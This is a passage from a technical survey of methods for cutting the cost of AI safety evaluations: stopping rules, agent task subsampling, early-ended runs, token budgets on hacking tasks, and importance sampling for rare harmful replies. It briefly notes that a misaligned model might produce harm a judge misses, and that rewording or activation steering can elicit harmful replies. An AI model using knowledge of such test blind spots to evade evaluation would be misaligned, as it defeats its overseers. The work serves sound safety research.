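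*CELEUS* (2026), published in June, combines anytime-valid intervals with a surrogate. A smaller language model helps to predict the loss on each item. The method favours items where the prediction is likely to be wrong, and corrects for this choice much as Factorized Active Querying does. To reach an interval 5 points wide, it needed these median numbers of labels:

| Test | Random items, anytime-valid | CELEUS | Saving |
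|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews | 6,889 | 3,156 | 54% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 8,144 | 3,242 | 60% |
| AG News, news topics | 15,336 | 5,840 | 62% |

In a simulation designed to expose the problem, the intervals of an earlier method, Cer-Eval, missed the true score 16.1% of the time when it stopped, instead of the intended 5%. CELEUS missed it 2.1% of the time, but needed more items. About 1,540 random items, chosen in advance and checked once, are always enough for an ordinary 95% interval of the same width on a pass-or-fail score, and CELEUS needed two to four times as many.

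The saving also applies only to labels, because the tested model had to answer every item before the selection began. An experiment on toxic text is closer to a safety evaluator's situation, since the selection there used only the smaller model's answers. In that experiment, CELEUS needed 529 evaluations and random selection needed about 746, a saving of 29%. Even this figure may overstate the saving, because the researchers chose one of the method's settings after trying five on the same data.

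Zhou and colleagues extend anytime-valid testing to an auditor who searches for a group of inputs on which a model does badly. Their tests sometimes proved such a weakness with as few as 20 observations. But they prove that no valid test can reliably pass a model before the auditor has used up a budget set in advance, because further searching might still find a weakness. In their experiments, auditors with weak search strategies often passed faulty systems.

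### A precise estimate or a settled decision

Arviv and colleagues distinguish stopping because an estimate is precise from stopping because the score is clearly on one side of a threshold. The two rules can require very different numbers of runs. After 4 failures in 10 runs, a 95% credible interval for the failure rate runs from 17% to 69%. A rule that requires a 97% interval 5 points wide would continue for about 1,800 runs to learn whether the rate is nearer 38% or 42%. For a developer with a 5% limit, nearly all of those runs have no value of information, because the interval after 10 runs is already entirely above the limit.

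The same precision rule can stop testing too early when the failure rate is close to the limit. After 12 failures in 310 runs, with a uniform prior, the 97% interval runs from about 2% to 7% and is just under 5 points wide. That satisfies the precision rule, but the model still has a 22% chance of being over the limit. A developer who wants that chance below 5% has to continue testing.

A limited budget can end the test even sooner. If the developer can do only 100 runs and clears models by the posterior rule, the test ends at the second failure, because a model with two failures needs at least 123 runs to pass. Arviv and colleagues call this *futility stopping*. The test would end even if both failures came in the first 40 runs, when the estimated rate is still very uncertain.

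Stopping as soon as the decision is settled can leave too little information for other uses. The model passes after 58 clean runs, but the 95% interval for its failure rate extends from 0.04% to 6%. If someone multiplies that rate by the expected number of attacks to estimate the harm from release, the highest estimate will be more than 100 times the lowest. Someone who needs the estimate of harm should keep testing after the model has passed.

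## Agent tests, where a single run is long

A stopping rule reduces the number of runs, but each remaining run of an agent test can still take hours. PaperBench gives an agent 12 hours to replicate each research paper, and MLE-Bench gives it 24 hours for each competition. Hugging Face's article on evaluation costs, which comes from the EvalEval Coalition, a group that collects evaluation results in a shared format, compares how far evaluators can shorten different tests without losing the ranking of models:

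| Kind of test | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|
| Single-answer questions | 100 to 200 times |
| Agent tasks | 2 to 3.5 times |
| Tasks that train a model | almost none |

### Why the savings shrink

Much of the difference comes from test size. At a success rate of 50%, a random sample of 100 questions from a test of 14,000 has a standard error of 5 percentage points and uses less than 1% of the test. For the same precision, an evaluator needs 84 tasks from a suite of 500 (about a sixth) and 34 from a suite of 50 (about two thirds). Agent suites usually contain dozens or hundreds of tasks, so an evaluator can skip far fewer of them.

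A surrogate also learns less from each agent task. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found that the average correlation between agents' results on two tasks ranged from only 0.03 to 0.30 across eight benchmarks. In a Gaussian process, a noise-free result on one task reduces the variance of the prediction for another by the square of their correlation, which is 9% at 0.30 and 0.1% at 0.03. There is also little past data to fit the surrogate to, since seven of the eight benchmarks had results from only 13 to 38 agents.

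Agent test results are noisy. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) reports that about a third of the agent–task pairs on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, had both successful and failed attempts. A new scaffold can also change which tasks are difficult for an agent, even with the same underlying model.

When an agent's task is to train a model, training takes most of the time, and a surrogate for the agent does not speed it up. The training can instead be done in advance. *AutoLLMResearch* (2026) provides results from more than a million GPU-hours of experiments, which an agent can look up in under a second. This works only while the agent chooses among settings that someone has already tried, because any new training code it writes still has to be run.

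### Choosing fewer tasks

Ndzomga proposes running new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, since these have the most Fisher information. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, reducing their number by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3. The EvalEval comparison takes its figure for agents from this result. Rankings stayed similar, with average correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 for the best selection method on each benchmark. Score predictions were less stable, accounting for 90% of the variation between agents in the easiest comparison but only 54% in the hardest.

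Ndzomga therefore advises against using the filter for claims about absolute capability, which a release threshold requires. The filter also drops the tasks that almost no earlier agent has solved, so it can miss new dangerous abilities, as the methods for question sets can. It needs full-benchmark results from five to ten agents before it can be used, or from about 15 for stable results.

Later studies give a wider range of savings. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, used completed runs to find how many tasks it takes to tell which of two agents is better. A number of tasks counted as enough if it led to at most 5% wrong decisions in each direction and left at most a quarter of the comparisons unresolved. This took 15% of the tasks on AppWorld, where agents operate apps, 25% on τ-bench, and 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs.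 On SWE-bench Lite, even 95% was not enough, but fewer tasks were enough when the question was whether one agent led by more than 5 or 10 points.

SWE-bench Verified is much easier to shorten if the evaluator wants only an approximate score. Asgari and colleagues grouped its tasks by features such as software project and description length, then took tasks from each group in turn. For GPT 5.2 Codex, running 100 of the 500 tasks reduced the cost from $225 to $47 and gave a success rate within 0.8 points of the full result. The median error across 13 agents was 1.8 points, compared with 3.3 for randomly chosen tasks. But on USACO, a set of programming competition problems, the same method had a median error of 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for randomly chosen tasks. An evaluator would need past results to know whether the method would be more accurate than random selection on a given benchmark.

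*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies a data-analysis agent at Meta that developers test repeatedly as they change it. A full run of its 519 questions takes about three hours. She and Lin fitted several methods to 287 earlier runs and tested them on the next 287. With 200 questions, the average error was 1.79 points for random selection, 1.40 for a fixed set covering the range of difficulty, and 1.03 for an adaptive test that estimates several abilities. Without refitting, the fixed set had an error of 1.47 points on five other families of agents. Choosing the set from one day of past runs worked about as well as using four weeks of runs, probably because the agent was changing slowly.

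*SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents can find and repair security flaws. Selecting from existing tasks is not enough if the most informative task has yet to be written, so the system also creates tasks. It uses item response theory to identify ability levels that the existing tasks measure poorly, then has language models write new tasks for those levels. Starting from the same 150 tasks, it needed 244 in total to reduce the largest gap in information to 30% of its initial size, compared with 328 when tasks were written at random and 346 when they were planned all at once.

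Most of those 244 tasks were there from the start. SecProbe added 94, just over half the 178 that random synthesis added. However, this measure favours SecProbe, which chooses tasks to close that gap. Luo and colleagues ran a fairer test on models that had not been used to build the task pool. Adaptive selection needed 140 tasks to estimate those models' abilities to a given accuracy, while random selection needed 181.

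These results allow a comparison with both the full test and random selection:

| Study and aim | Saving over the full test | Saving over random tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues, score on SWE-bench Verified | 5 times | about 2.3 times |
| She and Lin, adaptive estimate of the score | 2.6 times | about 1.6 times |
| Luo and colleagues, ability of new agents | 2.5 times | 1.3 times |

Savings could therefore exceed 3.5, but they seem unlikely to go far above it in suites this small. The advantage over randomly chosen tasks is close to what several methods achieved on short safety questions.

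Finding failures calls for different tasks from estimating a score. When Asgari and colleagues asked a language model to judge the difficulty of each SWE-bench Verified task, the 100 it rated hardest exposed a median of 53 failures, compared with 27 for random tasks. But the hard tasks cost $80 to run and the random ones $45, or about $1.50 and $1.60 per failure, so choosing hard tasks has little advantage when the budget is set in dollars.

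Choosing which tasks to repeat can help more. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) used Thompson sampling to choose among 70 airline customer-service scenarios, giving more weight to failures with serious consequences, such as a mistaken payment. The method yielded five times as much discovery per dollar and reduced spending on scenarios the agent never failed from 34% of the budget to 2.8%. The advantage shrank as the budget grew.

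### Ending a run when its outcome is clear

A run may continue long after its outcome is settled. In one 45-step software repair, an agent made its only change to the code at step 23 and spent the rest of the run testing it. *EarlyEval*, from September 2026, introduces a method for ending such runs early. The method trains two classifiers on other agents' recorded runs of the same benchmark. One estimates the probability that a run will succeed, and the other estimates the probability that it will fail. Both use signs such as repeated actions, error messages and passed tests. After every step, the method stops the run and records the predicted result if either probability has reached a threshold.

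On SWE-bench Verified, with a threshold of 95%, the method stopped 35% of the runs early and predicted the outcome correctly for 95% of those. It saved 26% of the steps, 33% of the input tokens and 29% of the output tokens. The success rates of the 16 agents changed by an average of 1.1 points, and the rank correlation with the full results was 0.991. On TerminalBench and Toolathlon, a test of tool use, the rank correlations were 0.959 to 0.994. The errors are small partly because the researchers set the threshold for each benchmark to keep the average error at about two points or less.

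Runs with an unfamiliar scaffold were harder to predict than runs by an unfamiliar model. On TerminalBench, the method saved 25% of the steps when the training data contained no runs by the same model, but only 18% when the data contained no runs with the same scaffold. The method also needs completed runs to learn from, so it cannot help with the first evaluation on a new benchmark.

Only the failure classifier was reliable on TerminalBench and Toolathlon, so the rankings there used it alone. Each of its mistakes turns a success into a failure, so mistakes can only lower the score. In a test of dangerous capability, such mistakes make the model look safer than it is. On Toolathlon, the classifier stopped 27.6% of the runs, and 3.4% of those would have succeeded, which lowered the average score by 0.9 points. On TerminalBench, one agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.6 points.

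An evaluator could correct the bias from early stopping by letting a random tenth of the stopped runs finish and counting each success among them ten times. That would keep about nine tenths of the saving and remove the bias on average. With 1,000 Toolathlon runs, however, the correction would have a standard error of about 0.9 points, as large as the bias. *EarlyEval* recommends early stopping for comparing versions during development, and full runs for final scores.

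Stopping early could be combined with choosing fewer tasks. Ndzomga's median reduction of 58% and a further 26% saving in steps would together cut the work by a factor of about 3.2. The true figure is probably lower, because the outcomes of medium-difficulty tasks are also the hardest to predict.

### When a larger budget changes the answer

AISI has found that many agent runs are already too short. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published in March 2026, reports tests on hacking tasks by AISI and the security firm Irregular. Older models usually stopped making progress early, but models released since November 2025 could make productive use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number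 of percentage points to the success rate.

AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. Suppose the developer of such a model will add safeguards if the rate at 50 million tokens exceeds 10%. With a billion tokens for testing, it could do 500 short runs, which would give an estimate near 5% with a standard error of 1 point. Under a stopping rule, the developer would soon conclude that the rate is below 10%. More short runs would only strengthen this wrong conclusion, because they reduce the estimate's noise but not its bias. The same billion tokens would be enough for 20 long runs, whose estimate would centre on 30% with a standard error of 10 points.

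Fixed token limits also distort results most on the hardest tasks. AISI's follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, reports that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly as a power of the time a skilled person would take, with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. One simulated network attack takes an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. When the limit was raised from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the longest hacking tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time went from about 2 hours to 14.

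A larger budget helps on only some tests. AISI found that every model levelled off within its usual budget on HealthBench, a medical test, and suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that most models stopped improving within about 50 calls on Cybench's hacking puzzles, but DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving new ones after 800. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), a larger budget worsened the agent's result on one astronomy task when the agent had little information, but improved it when the agent knew more about the required output.

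An evaluator can look at the failed runs to check whether the token limit is likely to matter. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports a joint exercise in which 19% of failed Cybench runs had reached the token limit in one case and about 81% in another. If most failed runs ended because the tokens ran out, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

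At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, ten attempts at each of 200 tasks would cost around $20,000, so a large developer is again limited more by time than by money.

### Combining short and long runs

An evaluator can use many short runs for precision and a few long ones to correct their bias. Let x_i be 1 if the agent solves task *i* within the short budget, and y_i be 1 if it does so within the long one. The evaluator makes short runs on all N tasks and continues n of them, chosen at random, to the long budget. The estimate is

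Ŝ = (1/N) · Σ_i x_i + (1/n) · Σ_j (y_j − x_j)

where *j* covers the n tasks with long runs. The first term is the short-run score, and the second is the average gain from continuing. This estimate is unbiased whatever the shape of the growth, because it measures the gain directly. The log of a long run already contains the short result, so the evaluator doesn't have to run those tasks twice. The exception is an agent that knows its budget and plans accordingly, since a run cut short in the log would then differ from a run with a short limit.

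Short runs can replace more of the long runs when the two success rates are closer. In hacking tasks, an agent that has succeeded early cannot later fail, so the gain from running longer is 1 with a probability equal to the difference between the two rates, and 0 otherwise. If the short rate is 5% and the long rate is 30%, the gain has a variance of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.19, compared with 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the long result alone. Even with unlimited short runs, the evaluator would need only 11% fewer long runs for the same precision. If the short rate were 25%, the variance of the gain would fall to 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.05, and the evaluator would need 77% fewer.

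A surrogate can save more by assuming a shape for the growth. The simplest version of AISI's pattern is

S(b) = S(b₀) + k · log₂(b/b₀)

where S(b) is the success rate with a budget of *b* tokens, b₀ is a starting budget, and *k* is the gain from each doubling. If the rate is 5% at 2 million tokens and 16% at 8 million, *k* is about 5.4 points and the prediction for 50 million is 30%. But if the growth stopped at 10 million tokens, the rate would level off at about 17%. Runs of up to 8 million tokens would look the same in both cases, however many the evaluator made. Separating the two predictions by two standard errors would take about 54 new long runs, or about 31 if the evaluator continued existing runs and measured the gain after 8 million tokens.

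*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four systems kept improving, but the gain from each tenfold increase in budget eventually shrank, and at the largest budgets it fell below the gain expected from making more independent attempts. A straight line fitted to the middle of the range would therefore overestimate performance at the largest budgets. For an individual task, it could also underestimate performance, since an agent may make no visible progress until it finds the step that solves the task.

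The surrogate also has to account for unfinished runs. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) uses methods from survival analysis, which statisticians developed for studies that end while some patients are still alive. If an agent has not succeeded after 2 million tokens, the evaluator knows only that it needs more than 2 million or would never succeed, so it would be wrong to count the run as a failure at 50 million. But if every run stops at 2 million, survival analysis cannot estimate the success rate beyond that point without an assumption about how it grows with more tokens.

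Other methods that combine cheap and expensive measurements have the same problem. *Beyond Static Bias* (2026) gives a method for choosing when to switch from a weak automatic judge to a more reliable check, but it requires a known bound on how much the two can differ. For agent runs, that bound would be the largest possible gain from increasing the short budget to the long one, which is what the evaluator is trying to find out. Results from older models could suggest a bound, but AISI found that newer models gain more from additional tokens. AISI is developing ways to forecast long runs from cheaper ones but has not yet published a method.

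Until such forecasts are reliable, an evaluator could run every task to a moderate limit and continue a random selection of the unfinished ones. Tasks that would take a person longer should have a higher chance of selection, since the limit is more likely to cut them off. The evaluator can correct for these unequal chances by weighting each gain. The budget for the continued runs should reflect what a determined attacker could afford, which will increase as tokens become cheaper.

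### Saving runs and saving days

Waiting for each result before choosing the next task costs more time when the tasks are long. Suppose a test has 200 tasks of eight hours each and the developer can run 50 at once. An adaptive method needs only 40 tasks:

| Plan | Total agent time | Time until the last result |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 tasks, 50 at once | 1,600 hours | 32 hours |
| 40 tasks, chosen one at a time | 320 hours | 320 hours |
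| 40 tasks, chosen in batches of ten | 320 hours | 32 hours |
| 40 tasks, chosen in advance | 320 hours | 8 hours |

Choosing tasks one at a time takes more than 13 days, and batches of ten take as long as the full test because 40 of the 50 slots stay idle. The only plan that saves both runs and days does not adapt to the results. She and Lin likewise deployed fixed sets of questions at Meta because their evaluation system runs questions in parallel, even though adaptive testing was more accurate.

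With only ten slots, the full test would take 160 hours and adaptive batches of ten would still take 32. Real batches would take somewhat longer, because each one lasts as long as its slowest run. If nine runs finish in two hours and the tenth takes eight, nine slots are idle for six hours.

Ending runs early avoids much of this waiting because it doesn't depend on results from the other tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, *EarlyEval* stopped 14% of runs as predicted failures and saved 15% of all steps, so those runs would have been longer than average. Running several shorter attempts in parallel instead of one very long one can also save days, as long as the evaluator can recognise a success and the task doesn't require one long chain of work.

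Saving tokens may not save a proportional amount of time either. *Timely Machine* (2026) points out that an agent's elapsed time includes the time its tools take. If a step takes one minute of writing and nine minutes of running a program, halving the tokens shortens the step by only 5%.

Staff also have to build the environment, connect the tools and check that the grader works before the first run, and afterwards find out whether the model was at fault for a failure. Hugging Face reports that errors in the test environment occurred in roughly 40% of runs on two benchmarks, and that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original τ-bench. Reading logs also revealed that one scaffold had leaked test data. A surrogate trained on such results would reflect these faults as well as the agents' abilities.

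Language models can do part of the review. For each of their 353 tasks, Luo and colleagues had a model judge one submitted repair twice, and they sent the 41 cases in which the two judgments differed widely to a security expert. But when an expert checked 100 repairs that had passed the automatic tests, eight were incomplete, so passing those tests is not enough to skip the review.

If preparation takes 80 staff hours and reading a transcript takes half an hour, a test with 200 runs needs 180 staff hours and one with 40 runs needs 100. Cutting the runs by 80% reduces staff time by 44%. If the staff would read only 40 transcripts in either case, cutting the runs saves them no time. One person working 40 hours a week would need two weeks for the preparation alone, while all 200 runs would take only 32 hours on 50 slots.

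## Rare harms

Evaluators can shorten a test of common failures because even a few hundred runs contain many of them. But a severe harm may occur only once in a million uses and still determine whether a release does more good than damage. Suppose an ordinary reply is worth one cent, and one reply in a million helps somebody cause $100,000 of damage. The average reply then brings one cent of benefit and ten cents of damage, but an evaluator who samples 10,000 replies has a 99% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

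### What clean runs can rule out

If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that all of *n* runs are clean is

(1 − p)^n

At 95% confidence, the highest rate that the clean runs still allow is the one that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

For a limit of 5%, the formula gives 60 clean runs, close to the 58 that the uniform prior required. For a limit of one in a million, it gives three million, and one failure raises that to about 4.7 million. At $10 per run, the average cost of AISI's long hacking runs, three million runs would cost $30 million.

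Even a rate of one harmful event per million messages may be too high. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, which at that rate would mean over 2,500 events a day. A developer could need fewer runs by starting from a prior that favours very low rates, but most of the assurance would then come from the prior.

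### One bad prompt among good ones

A surrogate reduces the number of runs needed by assuming that similar inputs give similar results. Suppose a Gaussian process assigns two similar prompts a correlation of 0.95. A noise-free clean run on one reduces the standard deviation of the prediction for the other to √(1 − 0.95²), or about 31%, of its original value. Clean runs on several similar prompts reduce it further, and the acquisition function then selects prompts from other regions. If one word in the untested prompt triggers a harmful reply, the correlation was wrong for that prompt, but the clean results don't show this.

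Language models have failures of this kind. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to make them more persuasive. For one request, rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful reply from Microsoft's Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. A surrogate that compares prompts by the similarity of their text, as ProEval does for new tests, would have assigned much the same risk to both versions.

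Fitting by squared error also introduces the instability we saw with rare, large losses. After 100,000 of the one-cent replies, the surrogate would most likely predict no damage, but if exactly one of them were harmful, the average damage would be ten times too high.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes the harmful event more common during the test and corrects for this afterwards. Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives reply *y*, and let h(y) be 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise. Let q(y) be the probability of the same reply under a proposal, which is another source of replies, such as an altered copy of the model. The probability of harm is

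μ = Σ_y p(y) · h(y) = Σ_y q(y) · [p(y)/q(y)] · h(y)

The second sum is an average over replies from the proposal, so the evaluator can draw N of them and compute

μ̂ = (1/N) · Σ_i w_i · h(y_i), with w_i = p(y_i)/q(y_i)

The estimate is unbiased if the proposal has some chance of producing every harmful reply that the original model can produce.

Suppose the true probability μ of a harmful reply is 1 in 10,000 and the evaluator wants a standard error of 10% of that. With plain sampling, the relative standard error after N runs is √((1 − μ)/(μN)), so this takes about a million runs, of which about 100 are harmful. Suppose instead that the evaluator samples from a proposal that produces a harmful reply one time in ten and raises the probability of every harmful reply by the same factor of 1,000. Every harmful reply then has a weight of 0.001. The relative standard error is √(0.9/(0.1 × N)),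 so 900 runs are enough. About 90 of them are harmful, so the estimate is about 90 × 0.001/900, or 1 in 10,000.

Real proposals raise some harmful replies much more than others. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into two parts:

(relative standard error)² = (1/N) · [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here *r* is the probability of the event under the proposal. *D* measures how unevenly the proposal treats the harmful replies, and is zero if it raises them all equally:

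D = Σ_y P(y)²/Q(y) − 1

The sum covers only the harmful replies. P(y) is reply y's share of the total probability of harmful replies under the original model, and Q(y) is its share under the proposal.

Suppose there are two kinds of harmful reply, each accounting for half of the original probability. The proposal still produces a harmful reply one time in ten, but it produces the second kind only once in 10,000 runs. *D* is then about 249, and the evaluator needs 250,000 runs instead of 900. Someone who stops at 900 has a 91% chance of never seeing the second kind. The estimate is then near 1 in 20,000, half the true figure, and because all the observed weights are equal, the apparent error is still only 10%. In the other 9% of cases, a reply of the second kind appears, and its large weight makes the estimate at least six times too high.

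Equal weights are hard to achieve for long replies, because a reply's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the original model gives each of 100 tokens a probability 5% higher than the proposal does, the weight is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130. In an agent run, the multiplication would continue over many steps.

### Bayesian safety validation in aviation

Aviation engineers have combined a surrogate with importance sampling to test software that fails rarely. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, distinguish finding any failure, finding the likeliest failure, and estimating the probability of failure in operation. Their method attempts all three. A Gaussian process predicts which inputs make the system fail, and each round adds three runs:

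1. An input where the prediction is very uncertain, with some preference for conditions that are common in operation.
2. An input near the predicted boundary between passing and failing.
3. A random draw from the inputs that the surrogate expects to fail, in proportion to how common they are.

For a system that always gives the same result for the same input, the final estimate comes from the surrogate. With p(x) as the probability of input *x* in operation and g(x) equal to 1 where the surrogate predicts failure,

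P̂(failure) = Σ_x p(x) · g(x) / Σ_x p(x)

Moss and colleagues tested a neural network that detects the runway in camera images during a landing. A flight simulator generated the images from two inputs, the angle of descent and the distance to the runway. Their method found 571 failures in 999 runs, while plain sampling would have found about six. Its estimate of the failure probability settled at 0.58% after just over 400 runs. Plain sampling would need about 17,000 runs to estimate such a rate to within 10%. Nobody knows the detector's true failure rate, so the estimate could still be wrong even though it settled.

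A search that finds many failures, like ProEval's, can give a poor estimate of their probability. On a test problem with two separate failure regions and 90 runs, Moss and colleagues compared their three ways of choosing inputs:

| How the method chose inputs | Runs that failed | Error in the estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain inputs only | 4% | 4% |
| Boundary only | 41% | 94% |
| Predicted failures only | 71% | 22% |
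| All three | 30% | 3.6% |

Without deliberate exploration, the boundary search tended to stay at the first failure region it found.

The runway detector is much easier to test than a language model. With two inputs, 999 runs are enough to try nearly every combination of about 32 values of each. Covering ten inputs as densely would take about 10¹⁵ runs, and the wording of a prompt cannot be described by ten numbers. The method could still suit a scenario with a few adjustable features, such as the amount of money an agent handles and how closely a supervisor appears to watch it.

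The engineers also had to specify how often each descent angle and distance occurs. Moss and colleagues emphasise that the estimated probability depends largely on these frequencies, and suggest learning them from flight records. Their method requires only that they can supply inputs and observe the results. They were using it to supplement the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

### The same prompt, many replies

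A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so evaluators must distinguish the probability of harm for one prompt from the probability over all the prompts people send. Most safety tests sample one or a few replies per prompt. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five open models with safety training and sampled 10,000 replies to each request from each model. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

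Angell and colleagues then estimated these probabilities by importance sampling. For the proposal, they shifted the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes between prompt and reply, so that it produced harmful text more often. They used an automatic search to set the strength of the shift and how much the unaltered model contributed to each reply, which kept the importance weights moderate. Their estimates generally matched those from plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in reply to innocent questions, and its advantage over plain sampling was bigger where the behaviour was rarer.

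According to Angell and colleagues, 500 replies are enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. Their reference estimates cannot confirm this closely, because at that rate 10,000 plain samples contain one harmful reply on average and have a 37% chance of containing none. The comparison also leaves out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful replies. Some of the estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, and the experiment does not rule out that the proposal missed the more common kinds of harmful reply.

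Yang and colleagues studied rarer events, whose probabilities they could establish independently. Their proposal is a copy of the model, retrained with a reward for a signal that tends to accompany the event and a penalty for departing from the original. The training needs no examples of the event, so it can be used before anyone has seen one. Yang and colleagues tested more than 300 events on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and on a version of Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. Each event was only the appearance of a particular token, which is much easier to define than harmful advice.

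With 128 replies per estimate on GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That can be precise enough for a decision. If the limit is one in a million and the estimate is one in 100 million, the true probability is still below the limit after a 16-fold error. But Yang and colleagues could check the error only because they knew the true probabilities. They also warn that nobody can prove from the observed weights that the proposal covers harmful replies that have not been observed.

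They also tried the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which repeatedly changes existing replies and favours those that score higher for the behaviour. In their comparison, it produced no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. Small changes to a reply seldom lead to a very different kind of failure.

Liu and colleagues' weighted ensemble sampling (October 2026) draws all its replies from the original model. It generates many replies in parallel, pauses them every few tokens, and copies those that seem likely to turn harmful. Suppose 100 partial replies each have a weight of 0.01, and two of them look worrying. The method might continue 50 copies of those two, each with a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004, and 50 copies drawn from the other 98, each with a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196. If five copies from the worrying group turn out harmful and none from the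 other group do, the estimated probability of harm is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.2%. Each group keeps its total weight, so the estimate is unbiased even if the predictions of harm are poor.

Bad judgement does make the estimate noisier. Liu and colleagues tested a small story-writing model with a prompt that led to a toxic story about once in 80,000 replies. With 14,336 replies per estimate, the best version of their method, which grouped partial replies first by the model's activations and later by a toxicity score, was 2.2 times as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping by the score alone was only 0.38 times as efficient, and random grouping 0.18 times. Judging by the spread of the estimates in the same experiment, Angell and colleagues' method was about 0.6 times as efficient as plain sampling, far short of the savings in its own tests. The experiment used one prompt and a tiny model, and was run by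 the developers of a rival method, so it does not settle which method is better, but it shows that the savings may not carry over to a new task.

On harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the weighted ensemble's average estimates differed from the reference by 14% to 26% in three categories, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. These harms were not very rare, as their probabilities ranged from 0.25% to 3.8%. For the two more common categories, plain sampling with the same number of replies (1,024) would have been at least as precise.

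The weighted ensemble has an advantage if the definition of harm changes after the test. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for another story prompt until the event was almost seven times as common, then recalculated the probability from the old replies. The ensemble versions that used activations gave estimates within about 2% of the new reference. Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate 58% too low, because its proposal had concentrated on the original event and rarely produced the replies that the lower threshold added.

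All of these methods estimate how often a judge, either a classifier or a language model, labels a reply harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, a true rate of one in a million will look like one in 1,000, and no sampling method can correct that. Evaluators therefore need to check the flagged replies by hand, which is feasible when there are a few dozen. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge is fallible, and that a capable misaligned model might produce harm that the judge misses.

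### Climbing towards a rare event

Another approach divides a rare event into stages, each fairly likely once the previous one has happened:

P(event) = P(stage 1) · P(stage 2 | stage 1) · … · P(event | last stage)

Six stages, each with a 10% chance of being passed, give an overall probability of one in a million. With 1,000 runs per stage, the method needs 6,000 runs, and the relative standard error would be about 23% if all the runs were independent. Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million runs for the same error. In practice, the runs at each stage start from small changes to runs that passed the previous stage, so they are not independent and the error is larger.

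In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimated how often a certain token becomes a model's top choice after random text. They used models with one, two and four layers, far smaller than any frontier model. Reference runs on 4.3 billion random texts put the probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Their method changes the model's activations instead of the text, because activations can change by small amounts. It needs a statistical description of normal activations, and the estimate can be biased if that description is wrong. Some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any text.

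Earlier methods that searched through texts often found none that caused the event and returned an estimate of zero. Another earlier method, which recombines parts of activations as if they were independent, mostly overestimated the probabilities. Parulekar and Liu's estimates had less bias but varied more from token to token. Their method usually did best under a loss that counted overestimates and underestimates about equally, while the recombination method did best under one that counted underestimates much more. A developer deciding on a release might reasonably prefer the second loss, since an underestimate could lead to the release of a dangerous model. Parulekar and Liu describe their results as diagnostic evidence, not as a formal certification of safety.

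Outside evaluators usually cannot see or change a model's activations. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces RareTrap, a method that needs only prompts and replies. It converts 200 random numbers into a string of 40 tokens using the vocabulary of a small open model, which defines how probable each prompt is. It then moves in stages towards prompts with more severe results. Eshra and colleagues tested it on ten open models and on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 200 to 3,700 runs per estimate.

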